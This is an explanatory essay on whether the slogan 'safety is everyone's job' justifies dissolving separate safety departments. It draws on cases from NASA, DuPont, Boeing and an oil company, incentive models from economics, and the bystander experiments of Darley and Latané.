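# "Safety is everyone's job" as a reason for dissolving dedicated safety organizations

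## What the slogan says and what a reorganization can change

"Safety is everyone's job" is a maxim of safety management, common in aviation, oil and gas, and lately companies that build artificial intelligence. People use it in two ways. On the additive reading, everyone in an organization has safety duties, and the organization also has an office whose staff work only on safety. For example, a welder checks for gas before striking an arc, and a manager refuses to run a night shift two people short. On the substitutive reading, everyone has safety duties and the organization therefore does not need that office.

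Hardly anyone objects to the additive reading, in which everyone's responsibility for safety supplements the work of dedicated safety staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes a safety management system as "a decision-maker's tool, not a traditional safety program". An expert panel on Boeing quotes this description in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The FAA also relies on designated reviewers inside the manufacturers, so it evidently sees no conflict between giving decision-makers a safety tool and keeping dedicated reviewers.

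"Safety is everyone's job" can mean that everyone shares the duty alongside specialists, or that the shared duty makes specialists unnecessary. The dispute is over the second reading, which does not follow from the first. Everyone who spends a company's money has a duty to account for it honestly, but that does not mean the company can dismiss its auditors. Concluding from a shared duty that no one needs to specialize in it requires a further premise, such as that specialists add nothing other people would not do once the duty was clearly theirs, or that having a safety office does harm because people leave safety to it. Either could be true of a particular workplace, but both are claims about how people behave, and the slogan is not evidence for them.

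Manufacturers had the same argument earlier about quality. "Quality is everybody's job" is usually attributed to Armand Feigenbaum, the American engineer behind total quality control, but Peoria Magazine complains that people who repeat it leave out part of his message. Feigenbaum also warned that because quality is everybody's job, it may become nobody's, and he wanted someone to manage it visibly and at the highest level.

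The substitutive argument has taken different forms. NASA acted on a version of it in the 1990s, under the motto "faster, better, cheaper", when it cut back its own safety oversight of the Space Shuttle and left more of the checking to a contractor. In oil companies, it tends to appear as a rule that whoever runs a site is responsible for its risks. Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo (2020), in *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, studied one such company in 2016 and 2017. Its policy made business and operational managers accountable for identifying hazards and managing risks, so the safety experts at headquarters mostly gave advice and made few decisions. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, merged its safety and research work under a new vice-president in July 2026 as its head of safety left, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head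 of safety exits*. A merger like that could fit either reading, depending on details that headlines rarely include.

### Line and staff

Management writers divide jobs into line and staff. People in line jobs make and sell the organization's products, and people in staff jobs, such as those in the accounts and legal departments, support them with specialist help. In a chlorine plant, for example, the operators, shift supervisors and plant manager hold line jobs. They run the plant and answer for output, cost and schedule. The four people in the plant's safety office hold staff jobs. They write the procedure for entering a tank, investigate leaks and tell the plant manager what worries them.

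A safety officer's influence depends on the kind of authority she has. Suppose she thinks a unit should stay shut because of a slowly leaking valve. If she has only advisory authority, the plant manager can ignore her. Under compulsory consultation, the manager must hear her out but can still restart the unit. With concurrent authority, the manager cannot restart it until she agrees. With functional authority, she decides questions of valve safety herself. The organization chart may well show the same "Safety" box in all four cases.

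A separate safety organization is a unit whose main task is safety and whose head does not report to the line teams it reviews. Having its own box on the organization chart does not make an office independent. If the chlorine plant's safety officer reports to the plant manager, her office is not a separate safety organization, even if it is called one.

### Five things that can move

Moving safety staff, duties or decisions into line teams is usually called integration, and it may or may not leave a separate reviewer in place. Whether it does depends on where the safety people sit, who appraises and pays them, who controls their budget, who can stop the work, and who sees all the risks together. The slogan is about attitudes, but Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, argues in *Organising for Safety* that campaigns for hearts and minds seldom change a culture, because its real source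 is the organization's structure. Hopkins is also one of the three people who studied the oil company, so the two works are not independent evidence.

The most visible change is where safety staff sit. Staff embedded in a line team work with it every day and see things that people at headquarters don't, but they can still report to someone outside the team. After its 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, BP placed safety specialists in its operating units and had them report through a separate line to the top of the company. In the second part of their study, Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo (2020) recommend much the same design, in which experts work at the operating unit and answer to senior specialists elsewhere.

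The reporting line, the chain of managers who appraise, pay and can remove a person, influences that person mainly through appraisal. Large companies often try to combine local and central control in a matrix, where one person has two bosses. A plant's safety manager, for example, answers to both the plant's leader and the corporate head of safety. Monteiro and colleagues argue that the two lines seldom stay equal. Usually one boss picks the person, sets the goals and judges the results, and that boss's line becomes the solid one on the chart. The other becomes a dotted line, for communication. The first boss has more influence partly because of money, but also because people want the approval of whoever judges them. In the oil company, each unit's safety manager had a solid line to the unit's general manager and a dotted one to headquarters. At about the same time, the company reorganized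 human resources so that each unit's personnel manager answered to headquarters, so it evidently knew how to make a function independent of local managers.

The FAA uses employees of Boeing and other manufacturers to carry out some reviews on its behalf. After two crashes of the 737 Max killed 346 people, critics in Congress said that managers had put undue pressure on those employees to approve work (Fortune, 2024). Boeing has since restructured the management of the unit its reviewers belong to. An FAA expert panel, drawing on more than 250 interviews and seven surveys, judged that the change had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but that some remained, particularly through salary and through furlough ranking, which affects who loses work in a downturn. Managers who set salaries and promotions also typically investigated safety concerns, sometimes in their own chain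 of command, according to Skift's *Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says*. The panel did not count cases of retaliation, and Congress had not asked it to investigate particular incidents. In a September 2024 notice, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

Safety reviewers with secure salaries can still lack a budget for their work. Woods (2012), in *How to design a safety organization*, calls this problem "cold water and an empty gun". The safety group raises questions that hold up production (the cold water), but has nothing to offer when the line team asks for help fixing the problem (the empty gun). People soon work around the group. Woods, who advised the investigators of the space shuttle Columbia's loss, would give the group its own funding, enough to pay for things like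 new training, and would choose its leaders outside the normal chain of command. He admits that this means asking an organization's leaders to fund a group whose role is to question them. It also means spending the most when money is shortest, because production pressure is worst then. His proposal is a design he worked out after congressional staff asked him how to build such an office, and he reports no trial of it.

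Stop authority is the recognized power to halt or delay a launch, release or operation. A less visible form of it is the power to refuse an exception to a rule. Some organizations give that power to a technical authority, a person or office outside the project. The technical authority owns the technical requirements and must approve any departure from them. The oil company divided these responsibilities. Its engineering department wrote the standards, and the manager of each production site approved the waivers. When a revised standard required crews to separate and flare off gas during a certain well operation, one site decided to continue without the flare. Its own team did a simple hazard analysis and chose portable gas detectors as the only safeguard. The site approved three such waivers in two months without consulting the experts who had written the standard. Two hours into one job,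 on a day when nobody was monitoring the gas, a gas cloud caught fire and severely injured two operators.

Safety staff with access to top executives may still lack the authority to stop work. In the same company, a safety expert from headquarters found that crews were loosening bolts on pressurized pipe joints under a deficient procedure, to save time before maintenance shutdowns. The expert recommended an immediate halt but could not order one. The question went up to the head of production and then to the director of the business area, who agreed to stop the practice despite the effect on the schedule. These executives were unusually receptive, having commissioned the study because they wanted to hear bad news.

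A company can lose sight of its overall risk without anyone deciding to. TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, never put a severe nuclear accident on its central risk list, and it explained to Japanese investigators that nuclear safety was the responsibility of the department at the plant. The oil company had a smaller version of the problem. Two of its production facilities each took a safety system pump out for repair, which left each with just enough pumps and no spare. One analyzed the added risk and paid heavily for a temporary backup. The other filled in a form, concluded that nothing had changed and ran without a spare for almost two months, until the regulator noticed the difference between the facilities and shut it down. Headquarters had no part in the second facility's decision. Staff at the operating units also learned to go back and forth between two groups of central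 experts until they got the opinion they wanted.

An organization can also limit its safety officer to one department. One sample chart from the International Civil Aviation Organization's safety manual, included in SKYbrary's *Samples of SMS Organisational Structures* (2025), puts an airline's flight safety officer under the director of flight operations, with no responsibility for safety in other departments. SKYbrary describes this arrangement as typical of many organizations with good safety records, which is a reason to doubt that the chart alone decides the outcome. Monteiro and colleagues concede that decentralized structures can produce safe results. They chose their company because its safety function was highly decentralized, and they expected to find harm, so their cases are good evidence of how the harm comes about but not of how often.

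### One announcement, two companies

The five things can change separately, so an announcement may reveal very little about them. Two hypothetical chemical companies, Alder and Birch, each have five plants and a central safety office of ten people. Both post the same notice: "Safety is everyone's job, and from today our safety specialists will join the teams they support."

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
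| Where the safety people sit | Eight at the plants, two at headquarters | All ten at the plants |
| Who appraises and pays them | The head of safety, who reports to the chief executive | The plant manager |
| Who controls their budget | The head of safety, from a sum the board sets | The plant manager, from the operating budget |
| Who can stop a unit | The specialist on site, until the head of safety has reviewed the case | The plant manager, after hearing the specialist |
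| Who sees the whole risk picture | The two at headquarters, who read reports from all five plants | Nobody; each plant keeps its own list |

Suppose both companies have bought a bad batch of relief valves, which open to let pressure out of a vessel before it bursts. At an Alder plant, one valve sticks in a test. The specialist stops the unit, and the plant loses four days of output. When a second plant reports the same fault, the two people at headquarters connect the reports and have the other three plants check their valves. At a Birch plant, the specialist takes the same test result to the plant manager, who looks at the order book and decides to replace the valve at the planned shutdown in six weeks. This may be sensible, because most vessels don't need their relief valve in any given six weeks, and Alder may have lost four days of output for nothing. But the Birch manager is judging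 only one valve, and when a second Birch plant makes the same judgement a month later, no one in the company is in a position to learn that the batch is bad.

Alder and Birch are extremes. Even if each of the five things had only two possible settings, the same notice could cover 32 different arrangements, some of them unstable. If Birch's specialists had the formal right to stop a unit but the plant manager still set their pay, they might hesitate to use it, which is close to what the FAA panel feared at Boeing. The US rule on quality assurance at nuclear plants, which CustomsMobile reproduces, addresses several of the five together. It requires that quality staff have "sufficient authority and organizational freedom" to identify problems, and that they report to a level of management high enough to make them independent of cost and schedule.

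Outsiders seldom see what a reorganization has changed. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether the company's models could cause catastrophic harm. Dent (2026) relayed the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. A day later, Constantin (2026) recorded in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. Both accounts could describe the same reorganization, since a team can keep its name while its members start taking their goals and appraisals from someone else. To find out, an outsider would need to know who now appraises those people, who pays for their tests, and whether anyone can hold back a model on their recommendation.

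## The case for folding safety staff into the teams that do the work

A manager may want to fold safety staff into line teams for four reasons unrelated to saving salaries. The people who create a hazard know it best and can remove it early. A separate department encourages everyone else to leave safety to it. Specialists outside a team tend to arrive after the big decisions and have little influence over the small ones. A safety department can also spend most of its time on documents that protect nobody. Some evidence supports each claim, and many people who work in safety departments would agree with much of the argument.

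### Fixing problems where they start

Manufacturers worked out the argument about knowledge while trying to reduce defects. Suppose a factory relies on inspectors at the end of the line to pick out bad door hinges. By the time an inspector rejects one, the company has already paid for the steel and labour, and nobody may remember which machine slipped out of adjustment that morning. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who lectured in Japan in the 1950s, told managers to stop depending on mass inspection and to build quality into the product from the beginning. *TQM*, an overview of the quality movement's leading figures, describes statistical methods as the heart of his approach. People on the line measure the process as it runs, so they can catch a machine drifting before it produces a crate of scrap. Feigenbaum, another figure in the movement, thought that correcting mistakes could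 take up 20 to 40 percent of a factory's capacity, as if a second, hidden factory were running inside the first.

Toyota gave its assembly workers the right to stop the line. A worker who finds that a door won't close properly pulls a cord to call a team leader. If they can't fix the door before the car reaches the end of that work station, the line stops. This lets the person who first sees a fault halt production before a later step hides the fault behind a trim panel.

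This reasoning also applies to safety, because designers can often remove a danger that people who come later can only guard against. In 1984 a release of methyl isocyanate at Bhopal, in India, killed about 2,000 people. DuPont, the American chemical company, used the same substance to make an insecticide. Its research staff quickly developed a process that started from a less hazardous material, made the methyl isocyanate inside the reactor and used it up immediately, so the company no longer had to ship or store it. Klein, a DuPont employee, tells this story in *Two Centuries of Process Safety at DuPont*. A safety officer who first saw the old process after the company had built the plant could have asked for gas detectors and masks, but probably not for different chemistry.

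People who do a job also know how it is really done, which is seldom exactly how the procedure describes it. Provan, Woods, Dekker and Rae argued in 2020 that written rules can't cover every situation, so workers have to adapt them, according to *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), the Safety and Health Innovation Network's review of research on safety staff. If a central office treats every adaptation as a violation, workers may hide what they do, or follow the rules to the letter even when they don't fit. The four researchers want safety staff to spend more time with frontline workers and help them adapt safely. Woods also argued for an independently funded safety group, so he evidently thinks that such a group can be close to the work and independent of its managers.

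Toyota's cord works well for a fault that one worker can see, and a mistaken pull does little harm. A hazard that builds up slowly, or that lies in a combination of faults at different sites, like the bad relief valves at the imaginary company Birch, may not be visible to any one person. Deming made an exception for work in which some defects are inevitable but none is tolerable, such as making complicated circuits. He accepted that someone had to sort the good items from the bad in such work. Specialists can also get involved early without joining the line team. DuPont's central Safety Division, set up in 1915, reviewed every construction project at the design stage.

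### Someone else's job

After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, NASA enlarged the staff who checked the shuttle's safety, reliability and quality. In 1994 the agency asked Christopher Kraft, a former director of its Johnson Space Center, to lead a team to find large savings in the shuttle's operating costs. The *Report of the Space Shuttle Management Independent Review Team* (1995) estimated that as many as 4,000 people might be doing these checks, at a cost of more than $350 million.

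Managers, engineers and business staff had become reluctant to make decisions that involved risk, for fear of "persecution", and a parallel, independent safety organization had grown large as a result. Kraft's team called this a "safety shield". It thought that so many layers of checking made individuals feel less responsible, which might even make the shuttle less safe. In its view, the shuttle flew well because every worker had the astronauts' lives in mind, and the "paper world" of oversight gave only an illusory sense of security. It recommended a smaller safety staff and a bigger role for a single contractor, while keeping the "necessary checks and balances".

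The claim that oversight can weaken responsibility is plausible, but the team offered no measurements to support it. It also used the image of the shield for two different complaints, that managers hide behind safety staff to avoid making decisions and that people who dislike change use safety as an excuse to block it. The team predicted that critics would call its proposals a threat to safety and that many of these critics would be hiding behind the shield. That is a convenient belief, because it makes a well-founded warning look like an excuse. The team also did not want to spread responsibility over everyone. It complained, mainly with costs in mind, that none of the shuttle's many contractors felt responsible for the whole operation, and it wanted one company to take that responsibility.

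Andrew Hale, a safety researcher, gave a more exact account in 1995 of how a safety office can make managers careless. As the Safety and Health Innovation Network summarizes it, he distinguished three roles. An expert does tasks that need deeper knowledge than the manager has, a coordinator takes on tasks the manager is short of time for, and a controller does checks that managers probably wouldn't carry out properly on their own initiative. Coordinators free the manager to pay less attention to safety, and the manager may come to regard it as someone else's job. With controllers, the risk is that they point fingers and the manager becomes evasive. On this account, the harm depends largely on which tasks the safety staff take over, since a manager who asks a toxicologist about a new solvent is still thinking about safety.

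Safety professionals also worry that line managers will leave safety to them. When an international network of their associations drew up a framework for the profession, its drafters avoided the title "safety manager" so that nobody would think line managers could pass on their responsibility. But *The role belief plays in risk management* (Furst, 2025) describes supervisors who see meeting production goals as their own main job and managing workers' safety as the job of the safety staff.

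DuPont made its managers personally responsible for safety, and because they shared the danger, they had little need for a safety department to remind them of it. E. I. du Pont founded the company as a gunpowder maker in 1802, and a notice at his mills barred employees from any new or rebuilt mill until a member of top management had personally operated it. He lived on the site, in a house he had planned within view of the whole plant. At least one explosion severely damaged the house and injured his wife, and several members of the family eventually died of work-related causes.

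When DuPont later grew too large for the family to watch over every plant, it set up safety groups at all its sites. It then shifted responsibility from them to operations managers, on the principle that preventing accidents is "an integral part of the operating routine". According to Reliabilityweb's *The Principles Driving Safety & Reliability*, the key to DuPont's success was a belief that safety is everyone's responsibility, not that of one person, team or department. In practice the company held particular people to account. By 2003 its chief executive was also its chief safety, health and environmental officer (Verespej, 2003, *DuPont's CEO Takes the Leadership Role in Safety*). Line managers ran incident investigations and safety training, and the company tried to reflect safety in appraisals, pay and promotions. Furst (2022) objects to the slogan in *Saying everyone is responsible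 for safety is problematic* on the grounds that an organization can't practically hold a whole group accountable for what one person does. DuPont's approach avoids this problem.

Klein reports that DuPont's death rate fell about 98 percent, from 5.66 per million hours of exposure in 1910 to 0.09 in 1931. In 2003 the company put its rate of recordable injuries at half the chemical industry's average. But these are DuPont's own figures, and they can't show that line responsibility caused the improvement. For most of the years between 1910 and 1931, the central Safety Division was also inspecting plants, compiling accident statistics and issuing standards, so someone who favoured a strong central office could cite the same numbers.

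The doctrine did not prevent a disaster at La Porte, Texas, in 2014. More than 20,000 pounds of an extremely toxic chemical escaped at a DuPont insecticide plant. One worker collapsed, three others rushed in to help without taking any precautions, and all four died. A former official of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, recalls in a piece for George Washington University (2025) that its inspectors soon judged DuPont's "fabled" safety program a failure. By then the company had built a business on teaching its safety methods to others, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OSHA cites DuPont over safety concerns* (2015). We can't tell from one accident whether a different structure would have done better, and the inspectors' verdict covered the whole program, including its central staff. But the accident does bear on the claim that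 the people nearest a hazard know it best. Knowing the plant's daily work, as the rescuers presumably did, is different from having trained for an emergency that almost never happens.

### Late and easy to ignore

Safety staff can do little about the choice of a machine once the company has bought it, yet managers often consult them at about that point. Brun and Loiselle, who studied safety practitioners in Quebec, observed in 2002 that managers regularly asked for advice on specific technical matters but rarely on strategic ones, such as which equipment to buy. A survey of Australian safety staff by Borys and colleagues, published in 2006, found that they spent far more time on protective equipment, procedures and other measures aimed at workers than on the design and planning of the work. The Safety and Health Innovation Network, which cites both studies, warns that Australian practice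 may have changed since then. It also cites research on construction projects, which found that hazard controls were more effective the earlier the project team considered safety.

Low rank makes the problem worse. In a French survey described in the network's review, 44 percent of safety professionals said they were not included in management committee meetings, 45 percent felt isolated in their organization, and only 2.5 percent felt at ease negotiating with management. Safety professionals without authority have to rely on persuasion. Those in Australia most often used a business case or research evidence, and if that failed, they commonly cited policies or regulations. Both they and the managers rated citing policies or regulations among the least effective tactics, but it was still widely used.

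Provan, Dekker and Rae (2017), in *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs*, reviewed the research on what shapes the work of safety professionals and found 25 factors, which they grouped as institutional, relational and individual. Institutional factors include the law, the company's financial objectives and the place of safety staff in its structure. Relational factors include who has the right to make a decision and how well safety staff get on with line managers. They describe safety staff as challenging other people, using authority over them, influencing them or forming alliances with them. Only four of the 25 factors concern safety professionals' own beliefs, knowledge and skills. If the list is a fair guide, a company whose safety staff have little influence is unlikely to solve the problem by hiring more capable people.

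A company could respond to this evidence by moving the specialists into the line teams, where they would hear about decisions sooner. Provan and colleagues give some support to this, listing distance from the work as a disadvantage of having safety staff report outside the operational chain. But they also recommend that a company's most senior safety professional report directly to its chief executive, which would raise the safety function's standing. Moving specialists into line teams solves the problem of hearing about decisions late, but it does much less to increase their influence, because a plant manager who could ignore an adviser from headquarters can also ignore a subordinate, whose pay the manager now sets.

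This complaint seems to conflict with the one about the safety shield, but Hale's description of the coordinator explains how managers can both ignore the safety office and rely on it. A coordinator keeps the training records and arranges the emergency drills, which lets the manager stop thinking about safety, but has very little say in planning or designing the work. The company then gets neither the manager's attention nor the specialist's judgement. Dissolving the office might well improve things, but so could turning the coordinator into an expert with a say in design.

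### Safety work and the safety of work

Before a crew digs a trench, someone might fill in a twelve-page risk assessment, hold a short safety talk and photograph both for the client. None of this holds up the sides of the trench the way a steel box does. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, define "safety work" as any activity whose primary purpose is to manage safety, and "the safety of work" as the prevention of injury. Safety work may help prevent injury, but they argue that it is primarily a performance. Preventing injury is extremely hard to measure or demonstrate, so organizations offer evidence of safety work instead.

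Much of what safety professionals do doesn't change the physical conditions of work. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a critical blog post, describes a scheme that divides safety work into four kinds. Social safety work affirms that people value safety, demonstrated safety work proves it to outsiders, administrative safety work sets and follows rules, and physical safety work changes the work environment. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on the first three and had difficulty doing physical safety work within their organizations. They often couldn't say what a task was for, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. *Smoke Screen Safety* rejects the whole scheme because none of the four kinds covers helping people tackle risk, which it considers the purpose of safety. That objection concerns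 what safety professionals should do, and it doesn't justify the paperwork.

Many safety professionals share the frustration. In a 2018 study of the Australian energy sector, they described modern safety bureaucracy as a hindrance to safety, although running it was much of their job.

Kraft's team made a similar complaint about the shuttle. Crews replaced about 150 hardware packages on the orbiter between flights, yet missions averaged only ten anomalies, most of them inconsequential. The team concluded that much of the checking was unnecessary. It may have been right, but the low anomaly count isn't enough to establish that, because the replacements may have been one reason so little went wrong. NASA would also have had to know how many of the removed packages were faulty or about to fail. For the same reason, a good safety record alone can't show whether paperwork is necessary.

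Rae and Provan argue that organizations need safety work to convince customers, regulators and others that they are doing enough, and couldn't go on with their main business without it. Part of the demand for safety work therefore comes from outside. In a 2020 talk to Australian inspectors, Comcare's *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, the organizers asked what evidence inspectors rely on when they try to influence frontline work by regulating management systems. If a company dissolves its safety department while its regulator and clients still want the same documents, someone on the line team will have to write them, probably with less practice and in time taken from the job. The research on paperwork is a good reason to drop forms that nobody can explain, but a weaker reason to drop the people who fill them in, who might be more useful if they had time to look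 at the work itself.

### What Feigenbaum, Toyota and DuPont kept

*TQM* recounts that Joseph Juran, a founder of the quality movement, deplored what happened when companies delegated quality to lower levels. Top managers no longer thought it vital to take part, and in the end nobody in the company felt responsible. Someone who wants to dissolve a safety department could quote him, but giving safety to line teams also delegates it to lower levels, so his complaint applies there too if top managers stop taking part.

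Feigenbaum, the engineer best known for "quality is everybody's job," warned that everybody's job may become nobody's. A writer in Peoria Magazine illustrates the warning with a photograph of three baseball players looking down at a ball that all of them had gone after and none had caught. Feigenbaum therefore called for a dedicated department of quality specialists to support everyone who shared the duty.

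Most of the arguments for folding in safety staff are reasons to work more closely with them, which a company can do while keeping a separate reviewer. It can bring specialists in at the design stage, give workers the right to stop a job, invite the head of safety to the meetings where managers choose equipment, and get rid of useless forms. Only the complaint that a safety department makes safety "someone else's job" counts against having one at all, because it implies that the department's existence makes other people careless. Even then, dissolving the department makes sense only if the carelessness does more harm than the specialists prevent and no milder measure would fix it. DuPont's milder measure was to make line managers answer for safety while keeping the specialists. Kraft's team did not show that either condition held at NASA. Closing a department that produces only paperwork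 would do little harm, but the company would still need someone to do the safety work the department had stopped doing.

Toyota kept its specialists alongside the cord. Pulling the cord calls a team leader, but the company also had quality staff at headquarters and a central group of experts who taught its production methods to plants and suppliers. After recalling millions of cars in 2009 and 2010, it expanded its central quality organization with a global quality committee under its president and a chief quality officer for each major region.

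DuPont, too, kept a good deal at the centre after it made operations managers responsible for safety. The Safety Division could only advise the plants, but it belonged to the Engineering Department, not to the plants it inspected. It also trained many of the company's safety engineers, because few engineering schools taught the subject. After an accident in Louisville, Kentucky, killed 12 people in 1965, management told every site to review its potential for catastrophe, and in the following years issued company-wide guidelines on how to do so. After Bhopal, DuPont set up committees to write standards for 15 highly toxic materials, later more than 20, wherever it used them. In 2003, when Verespej described line management's personal accountability as the company's philosophy, DuPont still had a corporate director of safety and health and 750 safety, health and environmental professionals,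 about one for every 105 employees. It also had seven expert networks that looked for gaps in safety performance across its 367 locations.

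## The case for a separate safety organization

The best argument for keeping safety specialists outside the line teams is about incentives, and it applies even to conscientious managers whose bonuses, bosses and deadlines all push for output. Economists, psychologists and a political theorist developed the parts of this argument, mostly without safety departments in mind, so some of their results apply to safety better than others.

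### Two tasks, one of them measured

Around 1990, Americans were debating whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill students for the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a general theory of pay and job design that supports the opponents' point.

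Their reasoning also applies to a chemical plant. Suppose a superintendent is content to work 40 hours a week for her salary and to divide them as the company asks, say 30 hours on production and 10 checking relief valves. The company then offers a bonus worth £20 for each hour she puts into production. It can't do the same for the valves, because it can't see how good her checks are. She now works 50 hours, and she loses £20 for every hour she spends on valves. In the simplest version of the model, she stops checking them altogether.

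Holmstrom and Milgrom model an employee's pay as a fixed wage plus, for each task, a rate multiplied by measured performance. If the strain of the work depends only on her total hours, she will divide her time between two tasks only if an extra hour earns her the same in both. When nobody can measure one task, its rate has to be zero. An employer who wants both tasks done must then set the other rate at zero too, so the best contract is a flat salary, even if the employer can measure that other task perfectly.

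Protection against rare disasters is among the hardest tasks in a plant to measure. Suppose a careful plant has a one in 1,000 chance of a major explosion each year, and a careless plant has a one in 100 chance. Over ten years, the careless plant has about a 90 percent chance of avoiding a major explosion, compared with 99 percent for the careful one. The careless plant's manager will probably have collected ten years of bonuses, and perhaps a promotion, before anyone can tell the two plants apart.

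A flat salary gives up the extra output that a bonus would have produced. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to redesign the jobs. One person does the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong rewards, and another does the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker rewards and a lighter workload. In their model this is the best arrangement even if both people are equally suited to either job. For safety, this means a line team that earns bonuses for output and a separate safety organization whose members earn salaries that don't depend on output.

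This remedy works only if the tasks can be separated. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that an employer can't always separate quality from output, since a worker may always be able to trade attention to detail for speed. A safety officer can take over the valve tests, but not the care with which a fitter tightens a bolt. For work like the fitter's, an employer can use two other methods that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. It can monitor quality closely, as manufacturers who pay by the piece often do, or it can limit the activities that compete with a task it can't reward. Stop authority is a limit of this kind, because a superintendent who can't restart a unit until someone else has signed off on the valves has much less to gain from skipping the tests.

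Line teams have motives besides the bonus, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for them. They show that when employees can use work time for private business, a higher commission on the main job reduces the time they give to each private activity. A superintendent's conscience about valves should work the same way. She keeps checking them until another hour of checking matters less to her than the £20 she gives up. A strong professional norm therefore protects safety, but a bigger bonus weakens that protection. The conflict is also smaller when one task makes the other easier. Tidying a workshop may make production easier, so a bonus for output could encourage both. A valve test that shuts the unit for a day has no such effect.

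Liability can align the incentives for the two tasks more directly. In the model, a worker who owns her machine bears the loss if she neglects it, so an employer can pay her generously for output without ruining the machine. The du Ponts, who lived beside their gunpowder mills, had a similar stake in safety. But a modern plant manager can lose a job, some savings and perhaps her liberty, which is a tiny part of what the neighbours could lose in an explosion. Liability works best for harms small enough for the responsible person to pay for.

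The multitask model doesn't show that every company needs a separate safety organization, because a company could instead cut its production bonuses without reorganizing. The incentive from promotion is harder to remove, since a company that pays flat salaries may still promote the managers with the best production figures.

### Paying two people to disagree

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why two people who each argue for one side may find out more than one fair-minded manager who weighs both, as when a court hears a lawyer for each side. Executives may still prefer the single manager and find a safety officer who always argues for delay tiresome.

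For example, suppose an airline inspects a part every 600 flying hours and could change the interval to 800 or 400. Evidence that the part wears slowly would favour 800, and evidence of early cracks would favour 400. With both kinds of evidence, or neither, the airline stays at 600. Looking for either kind costs the person who does it the equivalent of £1,000 in effort, and succeeds 30 percent of the time. The boss can't observe effort, so she pays according to the decision she makes.

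One investigator who has to look into both questions gets a bonus if the interval changes. The chance of a change is 30 percent if he looks for one kind of evidence and 42 percent if he looks for both, because the interval changes only if he finds exactly one kind (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). The second search adds only 12 percentage points, so the bonus must reach about £8,300 to make that search worth £1,000 of effort. On average the boss then pays £3,500 for £2,000 worth of work.

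Now suppose there are two investigators, each paid a bonus only if the decision goes his way. Each wins 21 percent of the time, when he finds his evidence and the other finds nothing. A bonus of about £4,800 is enough to make each of them search, and the boss pays £2,000 on average. If each search succeeded half the time, no bonus could persuade the lone investigator to do both searches, because the second would be as likely to cancel the first as to help.

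A lone investigator's thorough work can look exactly like no work. If he finds evidence of slow wear and then evidence of cracks, the interval stays at 600 hours and he earns nothing, so once he has found one kind, he would rather not look for the other. A project manager who must also look for reasons to delay her own project is in a similar position, since finding one would postpone the launch on which her boss will judge her. With a separate safety organization, she can argue for launching while the safety staff argue for waiting. In this model, the safety staff don't need to be impartial.

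The argument also doesn't depend entirely on paying people for decisions. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, considers a boss who can pay for the information itself, and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

Both models need someone to judge between the two sides, and a chief executive who has already promised customers a launch date has taken a side. The airline example also assumes that each investigator can search without the other's help, but in a real plant most of the information about hazards starts with the line team. If that team expects safety staff to use its data against it, it may write less down or stop inviting them to meetings. Courts deal with this problem through rules that make each side disclose evidence, and a company would need similar rules.

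Safety staff rewarded only for delays would also have a reason to raise false alarms. A safety organization with a budget like the one Woods proposed could pay for an extra test when it objects to a launch, but then it would no longer fit the advocates model exactly. Its rewards would have to depend on the quality of its evidence, which is harder to judge than whether a launch went ahead.

### When everyone hears the emergency

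Shared duties can fail even when nobody has a bonus at stake. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put New York University students in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. Each student believed that one, two or five other people were taking part, but the other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker said he was prone to seizures. Later he began to stammer, asked for help and choked. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student couldn't ask the others what they were doing. The experimenters timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

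| Who the student thought could hear | Students | Reported before the voice cut off | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the student | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| The student and one other | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| The student and four others | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

In an experiment by Darley and Latané, students heard what sounded like another student having a seizure. Everyone who thought she was the only listener eventually reported it, but only 62 percent of those in the largest group did. Many of those who didn't report it had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right, so they weren't indifferent. Darley and Latané thought that the presence of other listeners spread the duty to act and the possible blame for not acting, and let each student suppose that somebody had already gone for help. They called this diffusion of responsibility. A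 pipe rusting beside a busy walkway might go unreported for the same reason. An inspector whose job is to check that pipe is more like a student who thought she was the only listener.

The victim's chance of getting help before the voice cut off, however, hardly depended on the number of listeners. Darley and Latané calculate the chance that at least one of *n* listeners helps as 1 − (1 − P)^n, where P is the chance that a given listener does. With the percentages in the table, this gives about 85 percent for one listener, 86 percent for two and 84 percent for five. But the larger group was slower to respond. After 45 seconds, a lone listener would have helped about half the time, and a group of five not at all. A delay like that is serious in a gas leak, though trivial for a slowly rusting pipe. But a rusting pipe makes no noise, and people may find it easier to ignore for years than a man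 choking for two minutes.

One variation of the experiment bears on the complaint by Kraft's team that NASA's safety staff made everyone else feel less responsible. In it, the other listener said he was a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital's emergency wards. All five students who heard this still reported the emergency, and no more slowly than the other students. Five people are too few to settle the question, and fetching the experimenter takes no medical skill, but the result doesn't support the idea that an expert's presence makes other people passive.

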